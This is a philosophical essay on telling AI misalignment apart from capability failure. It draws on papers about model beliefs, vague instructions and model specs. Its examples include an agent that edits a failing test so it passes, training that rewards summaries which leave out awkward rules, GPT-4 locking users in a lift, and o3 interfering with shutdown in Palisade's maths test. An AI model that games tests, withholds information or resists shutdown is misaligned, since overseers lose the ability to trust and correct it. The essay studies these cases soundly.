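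A pure text predictor should not favour the side of a coin that the assistant prefers, so this result counts against the strictest version of the operating-system picture. It doesn't show that an alien agent is hidden behind the assistant, because the network may have taken on the assistant's preferences as its own, or post-training may have made the assistant's traits more likely in everything the network generates. The researchers think observations like this do little to decide between the pictures.

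What the network's knowledge can prove depends on whether the network has aims of its own. If it does, the mistaken assistant in the long session could be hiding those aims, and the signal in the network would be evidence of a bad motive. If only the assistant has aims, the same signal would show that the network had the information, but the assistant that wanted the edit would not have had it.

An intermediate view is also possible, in which post-training gives the network a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Anthropic's researchers imagine a network that can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches,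 nobody lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened.

Training on automatic tests could produce something similar in a coding agent. Whenever a repair looked difficult, the network might switch from playing a programmer who understands what the developer wants to playing one who sincerely believes the test is outdated. Each character would act in good faith, but the choice between them would depend on which was more likely to get the tests to pass.

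## Whether the test fails if there is no single knower

If a network can switch from one honest character to another, a developer may look in vain for anything in her coding agent that knew what she wanted and disregarded it. This suggests a general argument against the knowledge test:

1. Only a subject with fairly stable beliefs can know what was wanted.
2. The network is not such a subject, because all it does is continue text.
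3. The characters it produces are not such subjects either, because they vary with the context.
4. So "the model knew what was wanted" has no settled truth value.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which leave out the conversation and the deployed system, either of which might know things. If nothing knew, "the model knew" would be false, as "the stone knew" is. The knowledge test would then give a definite but absurd result, that no language model is ever misaligned, however skilfully it cheats. "The model knew" lacks a settled truth value only if people use "the model" for several things, some of which knew while others did not.

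### Google Maps and the second premise

The second premise came up in the 2021 exchange about Codex between Rohin Shah and Adam Shimi, the commenter who compared Codex to a simulator. Shimi objected that Shah's words "know" and "motivated" assume an agent. He saw continuing buggy code with more bugs as intended behaviour, not misalignment.

Shah replied that words like "know" and "capable" don't imply goals, since it seems reasonable to say that Google Maps knows about traffic patterns. He didn't care what developers had trained the system for, only whether it solved his problem. He also argued that Shimi's reasoning would excuse many standard examples of misalignment, in which a system pursues exactly the reward its designers specified. Shimi accepted those examples and wondered whether Codex struck him differently only because its behaviour was so obvious. Shah thought this irrelevant,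 since a superintelligence bent on making paperclips would be obviously bad and still misaligned.

The Codex paper has an appendix on misalignment, and the appendix's main author then asked whether it credited the model with too much agency. Shimi read it and was satisfied that it didn't, because it defines "is capable" to mean that some prompt gets the model to do the task. He now agreed that "misalignment" was the right term.

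Shah and Shimi therefore agreed that a system without goals can be misaligned. They left open whether more capable models would become agents or remain simulators, and Shah said that nobody knew. Shimi saw some advantage in simulators, since they have no motive to do harm and a new prompt can redirect them. Shah thought that if a simulator were dangerous, developers should give it a motivation to help.

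The comparison with Google Maps supports less than it seems to. Google Maps has information about traffic, but if it sends a driver along the motorway when she wanted the coast road, having that information doesn't show that it disregarded her wishes. Similarly, Codex could know how to write correct code without registering that the user wanted correct code. And if all that matters is whether the system solves the user's problem, the verdict no longer depends on what the system knew, and something else has to separate misalignment from capability failure.

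Shah's remark also casts doubt on the first premise, because a route planner knows things without being much of a subject. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends this kind of everyday usage. It argues that ordinary practice gives us a reason to credit language models with knowledge, beliefs and desires, provided we understand these states in undemanding terms, though further evidence could overturn it. It calls for more caution about consciousness.

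Some philosophers would grant much less. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. They allow that people can still gain knowledge from the outputs. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk with a chatbot as make-believe and likens chatbots to scientific instruments. On views like these, the invoice agent's "this test is outdated" is like a thermometer reading, and the developer may learn something from it even though nobody has asserted it. But she would still have to find out why the reading was wrong. Even if we refuse to use the word "know", it is still an empirical question whether the network contained information about her wishes that could have affected the edit.

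### Belief as what predicts behaviour

Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if assuming it has them predicts its behaviour well enough, so there is no need to find an inner believer. Its best-known source is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the practical way to predict a chess computer is to assume that it wants to win and can see the threats on the board. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that the view requires patterns in a system's overall behaviour but no particular internal counterpart for each belief. A text predictor can therefore have beliefs if its text is predictable in this way, which makes the second premise much weaker.

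Dennett's strategy doesn't fix in advance which candidate is the knower. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* applies it to the language model itself. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants, apply it to the instance, meaning the model as it runs on one conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman reject the whole model as a candidate because no single set of beliefs and desires predicts what it does across all its conversations. An instance is easier to predict because it tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and pursues whatever goals its prompt specifies. A commenter on the Substack newsletter pauldfr suspects that much of the talk about role play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs belonging to the overall model. If so, the no-single-knower argument fails because the overall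 model is the wrong place to look for the knower.

Interpretationism has its own difficulty with the knowledge test, because it assigns beliefs and desires together. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), by Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, describes believing a claim as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the claim were true. Changing 110 to 100 makes sense if the agent believes that the test is outdated and wants to please the developer, but it makes equal sense if the agent believes that the test is correct and wants the tests to pass. The first agent is mistaken and the second is misaligned, and an interpreter can't tell them apart from a single edit. The interpreter needs to see many actions, and those actions have to form a coherent pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the worry that a model might have good internal representations while its behaviour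 is too disorganised to count as belief.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how organised it is. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether to test patients for kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. For every case, the researchers asked 16 separate questions. Three asked for a probability in some form, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. They then supposed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision j, the formula is

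logit P(yes to j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit(z) is log(z / (1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. The number z stands for the model's degree of belief, and α_j and β_j describe how it responds to that particular question. Suppose α_j is 0 and β_j is 3. A belief of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, so the odds of a "yes" are 4³ to 1, or 64 to 1. A belief of 0.5 gives even odds.

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other kind. For the most capable models, the predictions put roughly 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to make the same decision when the prompt called it a bet.

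For capable models, this is good evidence against the charge of disorganisation. But the beliefs are about matters such as who the werewolf is, and nothing in the set-up rewarded a model for acting against them. In the invoice case, z would be the agent's confidence that the developer wants the program repaired. Researchers could estimate it from the agent's stated probability, its reviews of other programmers' edits, and its choices when a repair is easy. If they estimate z at 0.95 and the agent edits the test anyway, an interpreter has to attribute some other desire to the agent, such as passing the tests. "It knew and did otherwise" would then be defined in terms of behaviour alone, though researchers could argue about whether the agent still had the belief during the hard repair.

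The study also bears on which candidate has the belief. For two of the models, Smolin and Wilder took a single case, had the model write out its reasoning five times, and sampled several probability estimates after each version. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from which version of the reasoning they followed. Answers that followed one version usually helped predict answers that followed another, but less well. So two sessions with the same weights and the same files can reach different beliefs about what the developer wants because they happened to reason differently. One session's conclusion is only limited evidence of what the other believes.

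### Chalmers's thread

Chalmers credits the thing we talk to with quasi-beliefs. Unlike Goldstein and Lederman, he prefers to identify it with a thread, a sequence of instances in which each takes over the conversation so far from the one before. He wants an interlocutor that actually processes the inputs and outputs, persists through the conversation, has coherent apparent beliefs and desires, really has the ones it appears to have, and forms a single unified system. The abstract model meets these criteria poorly because it never changes during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. An instance meets them better, but it ends whenever the provider switches the conversation to another model, for example from a standard model to a reasoning model, whereas a thread continues with a new instance.

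A knower could be real even if it is spread over several machines and models. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* sets out Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which people accept as real even though it also runs on hardware in many places.

The more serious complaint is that the standard for having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires is too low. Congdon points out that even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions by simple rules, would have quasi-desires. DeVita argues more generally, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, that interpretationist views ascribe mental states to AI systems too freely. This is a reason not to use such states as grounds for blame. It matters less for sorting failures, because the knowledge test concerns one specific piece of knowledge. ELIZA could not tell a request to repair a program from a request to correct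 a test, so it would count as ignorant of what the developer wanted, even if it had quasi-desires.

Beckmann and Butlin think Chalmers gives up too much to keep one interlocutor per conversation. The stored vectors that attention draws on from earlier tokens hold much more information than the text. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the 101st token has 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens. When a Claude model had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the line. A different model can't use these stored vectors, so if it took over after the words "His hunger", it would have to build its own from the text and might well end the line with "habit".

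Suppose one model reads the billing specification and recognizes that the developer wants a repair, but doesn't write this down. The provider then switches the session to a cheaper model, which edits the test. On Chalmers's view, the interlocutor that made the edit once knew what the developer wanted and lost the information, while on Beckmann and Butlin's view, the interlocutor that made the edit may never have known. On both views, the unwritten recognition was unavailable at the time of the edit, which is what matters for inferring a motive. If the first model had written "the total should be 110", the second could have read it, and on both views the editor could count as having known.

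The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the steps of the network's processing have too little psychological connection for anything to persist through a conversation, and he calls the apparent character an illusion. If he is right, whatever read the specification no longer existed by the time of the edit, even without a switch. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored vectors supply much of the connection he finds missing. Even if their reply doesn't establish a persisting mind, it works for the knowledge test, which needs information to reach the edit but doesn't require the same subject to carry it there.

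### How much the characters vary

The third premise is true if it means that one network can produce characters with different beliefs. But a character's beliefs may still be stable for as long as the character lasts. A man may know his neighbour's name when sober and forget it when drunk, but we can still say whether he knew it at a given time.

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish superficial roles from personas, which are stable profiles that a network can return to in unrelated contexts. In research they describe, models that convincingly played historical figures kept their internal signals for true and false largely intact, while emergent misalignment changed those signals more broadly. An agent that only talks like a pirate is probably still keeping track of what the developer wants. A deeper change of persona might alter what the network represents as true, so "the assistant knew" could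 be true early in a session and false later.

A persona also seems to persist through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation that leads Qwen 3 32B to speak as a conscious being and altered the network's stored activity for the model's own earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered model always called itself a "language model". This was a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that the character depends partly on a state that lasts through the run and is more than a reader's impression of the transcript.

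They propose two further knowers on this basis. One is the stretch of a conversation during which a single persona is active. The other is the set of mechanisms that produce a given persona wherever it appears, which would make the assistant the same mind in every conversation. The second proposal fits the knowledge test poorly, because such a mind is more like a group of people who have never met than one forgetful person. In the session with the missing note, it would have known the correct total a week earlier but been unable to use it.

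### Knowledge spread over several agents

Developers can also split a task among agents on purpose. Suppose one agent, the reader, studies the company's documents, and another, the editor, changes the code. The reader learns that invoices to business customers carry a ten per cent tax, but hasn't seen the sample invoice. The editor sees that the sample is for a business customer and comes to 100 before tax, but doesn't know the tax rule. The test expects 110, the program returns 100, and the editor changes the test.

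| Tax on business invoices? | Business customer? | Correct total | Reader can rule this out | Editor can rule this out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 110 | No | No |
| Yes | No | 100 | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | 100 | Yes | No |
| No | No | 100 | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent knows the correct total, because each is left with one row that says 110 and one that says 100. If they pooled their information, only the first row would remain. Logicians call this distributed knowledge: a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact follows from everything its members know, taken together. Writing P for the set of possibilities that an agent can't rule out, the fact has to hold throughout

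P_reader ∩ P_editor

which here contains only the case where the total is 110. If both agents also know that the developer wants correct invoices, the pair has distributed knowledge that she wants the program repaired.

The definition counts a group as knowing everything that follows from its members' pooled information, including conclusions that would take years to work out. It also doesn't limit who belongs to the group. The same network may be running in thousands of other conversations, and a stranger may have explained this tax in one of them. If "the model knew" meant that its conversations had distributed knowledge of the fact, almost every failure would count as a case where the model knew, including many that no agent involved could have avoided.

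Pooled knowledge is not enough to blame either agent. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) lists blame and legal responsibility among the ideas that depend on belief and intention, and in this case neither agent believed that the edit was wrong. If one nurse records a patient's allergy and another gives him the drug without having seen the record, the hospital had the information, but neither nurse knowingly harmed him. We might blame whoever designed the records. The developer of the two agents is in a similar position if she gave the reader no way to message the editor.

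The case would be different if the agents had kept themselves ignorant. For example, the editor might tell the reader to leave tax rules out of its summaries because those rules make repairs harder. The editor wouldn't know the correct total when it changed the test, but its instruction would be evidence that it preferred not to find out, and would be more revealing than what it knew about the total.

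Pooled knowledge is more useful for diagnosis, provided the pool contains only agents that could reasonably have shared what they knew. It shows that the system had already collected the information it needed, so a reader that understands documents better wouldn't help. The developer can pass the reader's finding to the editor and run the task again. If the editor now repairs the program, the missing message explains the failure. If it still edits the test, the developer should examine it more closely, because it now has the information.

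Training can lead one agent to leave out information the other needs, even when neither intends it. Suppose training rewards the pair whenever the tests pass. If the reader mentions an awkward rule, the editor attempts a hard repair and often fails, but if a short summary omits the rule, the editor changes the test and the pair is rewarded. Training will then favour short summaries, although neither agent recognises that the developer wanted something else. Judged one agent at a time, this is a capability failure, but a more capable pair could make the problem worse by getting better at leaving out exactly the rules that matter. The developer would have to change the reward, as she would for a single agent that knew the total was 110 and edited the test anyway.

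## Instructions that do not settle what was wanted

An agent with one stable set of beliefs still can't know that the developer wanted a repair unless she did want one. Nobody can know that a shop closes at six if it closes at seven, or if the owner hasn't decided on the hours yet. So there has to be a fact about what was wanted before anyone can apply the knowledge test. The invoice case has mostly supplied such a fact, because the developer wanted the program to add correctly, but an instruction can leave it out in several ways:

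- It is silent if it doesn't cover the point at all. "Make the tests pass" doesn't cover whether the agent may also change the code that prints the invoices.
- It is ambiguous if its words have more than one sensible meaning. "The tests" could mean the one that fails or all 40 in the folder.
- It is in conflict with another instruction if no action satisfies both. Standing instructions may forbid any change to test files when the only failing test is an outdated one. Some experiments on whether models let people shut them down raise the same problem.
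- It is disputed if the people who wrote it read it differently, each with a clear view of what it requires.

When one person gives an instruction that doesn't cover a case, is ambiguous or conflicts with another instruction, she may still want something definite. If the developer knows which tests she meant and the agent guesses wrongly, the agent lacked information that she could have supplied. But she may never have thought about the invoice printer. If the agent asks about it, she will decide on the spot, and her answer won't show what she wanted before.

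*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation of this kind. GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe, and released them only after the user said that some time had passed. Locking people in a lift and letting them catch the virus are both harms, and the First Law does not rank them. Asimov wrote it for fiction in 1942 and presumably had no view on the matter, so there was probably no wish of his for GPT-4 to know.

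### Exact outputs or properties

Beth Barnes, who worked on the Codex definition, repeated it in *Call for research on evaluating alignment* (2021). A commenter objected that the definition fails whether what the user wanted and what the model did are treated as exact outputs or as properties of outputs.

Suppose A is one particular 12-line repair and B is the change from 110 to 100. The developer can compare the two in full, so her preference for A takes account of everything she cares about. But the definition then requires the agent to be able both to write exactly those 12 lines and to tell when she wants exactly those lines. She would be happy with hundreds of other repairs, and there may be no situation in which she wants these lines and no others. The commenter doubted that this version was useful but allowed that it might be enough, since researchers need only a few cases to show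 that a model is misaligned.

If A and B are properties, such as "working code" and "buggy code", the conditions are easier to meet but prove less. The developer prefers working code if everything else is equal, but she may also want code that is short, clear and elegant. If the only repair the agent can write is a 2,000-line rewrite on the day before a release, she may prefer to keep the bug for another week. An agent that leaves the bug in place is then doing what she wants, even though it can write working code and can tell that she generally wants it. To show misalignment, researchers would have to establish that the agent could have produced a result she preferred overall, and that it understood how she weighs the things she cares about against each other.

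Barnes replied that she had been thinking of properties. She agreed that the definition had an unstated "all else being equal", but didn't expect this to change many conclusions at the time. She also said single cases are hard to judge, because a classifier that guesses at random will sort some requests correctly, and researchers could pick those as proof that the model can tell requests apart. Ideally, she thought, A would be the answer the user considers best and B would be every worse answer, though narrower categories are simpler to study.

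Her reply is convincing for the Codex experiment, and the commenter thought the paper's example would probably withstand the objection. Hardly anyone gains from an off-by-one error. But agents that work for hours on a large program make many more choices that trade one good thing for another, so the unstated condition matters more now than it did in 2021.

The ideal version has a different problem, because no user wants an answer she considers worse than the best one. She would therefore never want B, and the model would have no situations to tell apart. The second condition would have to require instead that the model can tell which answer she would rank highest. That assumes she has a ranking, but she may have none between an ugly repair today and a clean one on Thursday.

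### Ten developers and one instruction

Suppose ten developers share the invoice program and together wrote the agent's standing instruction, "Make the tests pass." The files now plainly show that one test is faulty, because it still expects 110 even though the company dropped the ten per cent tax last week. The agent corrects the figure to 100. Six developers think their instruction called for this. The other four think it never allowed an agent to touch a test, and that the agent should have reported the fault and stopped. All ten agree that the instruction ruled out deleting all the tests, although doing so would leave none failing.

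Vague words such as "heap" raise a similar problem. A thousand grains of sand can make a heap and three can't, but for some numbers in between, competent speakers disagree or don't know what to say. Two theories of vagueness give different accounts of the agent's edit.

According to supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. A sentence that uses the word is true if it is true on all of them, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither. If each developer's reading is acceptable, "the instruction ruled out deleting all the tests" is true, because it is true on all ten readings. "The instruction ruled out correcting the faulty test" is true on four and false on six, so it is neither true nor false. The agent can't have known that its edit was unwanted, because that wasn't true. For the same reason, there is no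 definite failure to classify as misalignment or lack of capability.

The theory has the odd consequence that "The instruction either ruled out the edit or it didn't" is true, because it is true on every reading, even though neither half is true on its own. A manager who insists that the agent either complied or didn't is therefore right, but she could not find out which by any investigation.

Epistemicism, whose best-known defender is Timothy Williamson, holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. At some exact point, removing one grain turns a heap into something else. Williamson explains our ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. The boundary of "heap" depends on exactly how people use the word. If they had used it slightly differently, the boundary would have moved a little, but our opinions about a pile near it would probably have stayed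 the same. A correct opinion about such a pile could therefore easily have been wrong, so it isn't knowledge.

On this theory, the instruction either ruled out correcting the faulty test or didn't. If it did, the agent failed without knowing it, so the failure counts as a capability failure under the knowledge test. But a more capable model wouldn't help, because no model could have known where the boundary lay.

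| | Correcting the faulty test | Deleting all the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who think the instruction ruled it out | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "It was ruled out", on supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | True |
| "It was ruled out", on epistemicism | True or false, but nobody can know which | True |
| Could the agent have known it was ruled out? | No | Yes |

Developers can judge an agent that deletes all the tests without choosing between the theories, because the theories agree about what that agent could have known. Developers could restrict the knowledge test to cases like that one. The theories disagree about whether the correction might have been a failure.

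Both theories are about what a shared instruction means. If the "user" in the Codex definition is one of the four who object, and she sends the request herself, what she wants is definite. An agent that doesn't know which of the ten it is dealing with then lacks an ordinary fact, which it can learn by asking her.

Supervaluationism also depends heavily on which readings count as acceptable. Suppose an eleventh developer sees nothing wrong with deleting the tests, because a tool could generate new ones. If her reading is acceptable, it is no longer true that the instruction ruled out deletion. He and colleagues need a similar limit for their "reasonable interpreters". An interpreter's way of reading a rule has to rely on the text of the rule, have some support in logic or practice, and lead to its verdict without contradictions. They then measure disagreement by entropy:

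D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. The entropy is 0 for the ten developers on deleting the tests and 0.97 for their six-to-four split, close to the maximum of 1 for two verdicts. Adding the eleventh developer raises the figure for deletion from 0 to 0.44. This suits a practical test better than a rule that one eccentric reader can overturn, but someone still has to decide how much disagreement is too much.

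The ten could also agree to go by majority, which would make it true that they wanted the correction. But a majority of six could easily arise by chance. If programmers in general were evenly divided, six or more of ten chosen at random would favour the correction 38 per cent of the time.

### How often readers disagree

AI developers have often settled what people want by majority vote. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two datasets of such comparisons. In MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of pairs, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, which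 has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, the figure was 24 per cent.

The researchers then labelled samples of the disputed pairs by hand to find the causes, and a pair could have several. Length was the most common, and was a cause in 38 per cent of disputed MultiPref pairs and 44 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. An unclear task was a cause in 20 and 22 per cent respectively. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One response described itself as robust and scalable, and the other displayed a command prompt as the program would.

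These figures imply that annotators disagreed partly over what the task was in about 8 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 5 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The share of unclear requests was probably higher, because the method detects an unclear request only if the two responses interpreted it differently. Most of the disagreement was over taste, and a model that wrote 350 words for someone who wanted 50 had usually understood the question.

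Reward models trained on these votes favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if the training data included every individual vote. A model trained with such rewards gets no sign that annotators disagreed.

Written rules, like matters of taste, can leave much room for disagreement. He and colleagues took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and had five openly available language models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

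The experiment probably overstates how unclear the constitution was, because the team turned rules for choosing the better of two responses into absolute requirements. It is hard to say whether a holiday packing list indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit, but easier to say whether it does so more than an insult. Still, the judges' disagreement had a pattern, in that they tended to read rules broadly, by their purpose, but less so for some rules than for others. On the five most disputed rules, telling all the judges to use the same method of interpretation, taken from how courts read statutes, generally brought their verdicts closer together.

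Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for weak points in a longer and more detailed document, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. They generated over 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered. The team scored every answer on each value, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured), and used the spread of the scores to measure how far the models diverged. Of about 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 produced wide divergence across most of the models.

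The team then had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check five OpenAI models' answers against the full Model Spec, and took the majority verdict. For 1.1 per cent of requests in a random sample of 1,000, all five answers failed the check or were too unclear to pass it. The rate was 5.1 per cent among requests on which the OpenAI models diverged strongly. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues argue that if five very different answers all fail, the document is probably at fault. In some of these cases, answering broke safety rules, while refusing broke a rule to assume that users have good intentions.

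That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the five models come from one company and may share a fault from training. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec, models are supposed to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The team attributes this to a tension between that principle and the one requiring factual accuracy, but the rule could also be fairly clear and all five models could have broken it.

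Disagreement among the judges matters more for the knowledge test. Each pair of judges reached the same verdict on 68 to 77 per cent of 5,000 answers. Corrected for chance, agreement among all three was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. One answer laid out a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. o3 passed it because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. If the Model Spec doesn't settle this, the model that wrote the curriculum can't have known that it was breaking a rule.

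Not every such disagreement shows that the document is unclear, since a judge can misread a clear rule. The researchers checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations and few from oversight. They also built the requests to be difficult, so the rates can't be applied to ordinary use. What a task rules out can be quite clear even when its instructions don't spell everything out. As far as METR knew, people almost never cheated on its tasks the way o3 did, which suggests that they largely agreed about what those tasks allowed.

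When the wording does leave room for interpretation, a model that breaks a rule can usually find a reading under which it complied. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) reports that its researchers could not tell whether models had misunderstood a rule or were engaging in motivated reasoning, which means arguing towards a conclusion they already favoured. One sign of motivated reasoning would be an interpretation that changes with what suits the model. Suppose the invoice agent takes "don't weaken the tests" to permit a correction when a repair would be hard, but to forbid the same correction when it reviews another programmer's work. If the agent had misunderstood the rule, it should read it the same way in both cases.

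### Knowing that a point is contested

The agent can't know that the ten developers' instruction ruled out correcting the faulty test, but it might know that they would disagree about whether it did. They would disagree whichever theory of vagueness is right. A natural reply to the whole problem is therefore that an agent in this position should ask.

If all ten would want it to ask, the knowledge test applies again, with A as asking first and B as editing without asking. An agent is misaligned on this test if it recognises the dispute, knows that the developers would want to be asked, and quietly picks the reading that saves it work. This holds even though the edit itself was neither clearly wanted nor clearly unwanted.

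But people can also disagree about when an agent should ask. Four of the developers may want it to ask before changing any test, while the others may be annoyed that it stopped work overnight over an obvious correction. Their answers can raise new questions too. If they reply "fix it, but keep the change small", the agent has to decide how small, and at some point it has to stop asking and act.

The agent also has to notice that the point is contested. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both which response annotators would prefer and how much their opinions would vary. Given one strongly disputed pair of responses and one undisputed pair, the best of these models identified the disputed pair about 62 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 65 per cent on HelpSteer2. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and ordinary reward models did slightly worse than that.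 The new models were built on Llama 3 8B, a small model, so present-day agents may do much better, but the result shows that a model can predict people's preferences without being able to predict where they disagree.

Evaluation methods of the time also penalised models for asking questions. The same researchers had a language model score responses to unclear requests. Responses that covered several possible meanings averaged 8.48 out of 10, and those that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. In six comparisons from a separate benchmark, one of the models had answered an unclear request by asking for clarification, and that model lost five of them. An agent trained on scores like these could learn to guess even when it recognises that a request is unclear. Its failure to ask would then be poor evidence that it hadn't noticed the problem or that it was indifferent to the developers, because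 it would have learned from its training that people would rather get an answer than be asked to clarify.

Published specifications leave much of this to the model's judgement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with higher authority. Where users and developers have stated no preference, the Model Spec supplies defaults, which OpenAI describes as a best guess. Agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while taking care over real-world effects. They have to balance finishing the job quickly against considerations listed in the Model Spec, such as avoiding irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the goal and reducing bad surprises. If it is still unclear how to apply the Model Spec, its opening statement of OpenAI's aims should help.

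In the case of the ten developers, this guidance favours a change that is easy to undo. The agent could correct the faulty test in a separate step and explain why. The four who object would still think it had gone too far, but they would lose little. Deleting all the tests does badly on all these considerations.

The April version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also classifies errors without separating them by whether the model knew what was wanted. Its "misaligned goals" category of risk includes misunderstanding the task, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, welcomes limiting execution errors to cases where the model understood the task but went wrong in carrying it out. But it suggests dividing the "misaligned goals" category according to why the model was pursuing the wrong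 goal.

The broad category makes sense for precautions, because a rule against irreversible deletions protects the user's files whatever the assistant understood. OpenAI's October 2025 version similarly lists limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of errors. To correct the assistant's behaviour, though, developers need to know whether it thought "clean up" meant "empty", or knew it didn't and deleted the files because that was quicker. They also need to consider whether the user had a definite idea of what to keep.

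Another approach is to rewrite the instruction. He et al. had a language model revise five disputed rules, and measured the disagreement among 12 simulated interpreters, each using a different method from statutory law. One rule said that responses "must minimize overall threats to humanity". Revising it to require that they "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered the average entropy from 0.413 to 0.033. The researchers acknowledge that agreement about a rule doesn't mean it captures what its writers wanted. Another revision replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery with a duty not to "promote or condone" them. Responses that have nothing to do with torture or slavery comply with the new rule, which may be why the interpreters agreed about it, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted models to speak out against torture.

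People can do the rewriting themselves. Dozens of people at OpenAI have contributed text to the Model Spec, and the company reports that they can often reach real consensus, especially after writing down a trade-off precisely enough to make their disagreement concrete. OpenAI doubts that more intelligent models will make this work unnecessary, because in matters of ethics and values "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make."

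The ten developers might do the same and agree that an agent may correct a faulty test if it reports the change. This would be a new decision, so it wouldn't reveal what "make the tests pass" had meant the week before, and it would be unfair to judge the agent's earlier correction by it. But if the agent has the new rule in its prompt and changes another test without reporting it, the developers can sensibly ask whether it knew what they wanted.

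## Changing the instruction to tell confusion from disobedience

Clearer wording can also help explain a failure that has already happened. Suppose the invoice agent changed the test after reading only "make the tests pass". Researchers can restore the files and run the agent several hundred times with the same instruction, then several hundred times with an added sentence saying that the company still charges the ten per cent tax. If the agent edits the test in 60 per cent of runs without the sentence and in none with it, misunderstanding seems to explain the edits. If the rate only falls to 55 per cent, misunderstanding can explain little of the behaviour.

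*Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of change a prompt counterfactual. It varies one factor in the prompt or the files, here what the model could believe about the user's wishes, and keeps everything else the same. It is worth running when two explanations predict different results. The method needs no access to the network's internal activity. Because it tests the model while it is acting, it also avoids the worry that a model questioned afterwards may only be judging a transcript. But it only measures how often the model does something across many runs. If the agent edits the test in 60 per cent of runs without the sentence and 20 per cent with it, it may have been confused in some runs and not in others, and the developer can't tell whether it was confused in hers.

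### Shutdown during a maths test

The method is central to a dispute over why some models resist being switched off. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down the machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of the first 100 runs, and sometimes did so even when Palisade had told it in advance to allow the shutdown.

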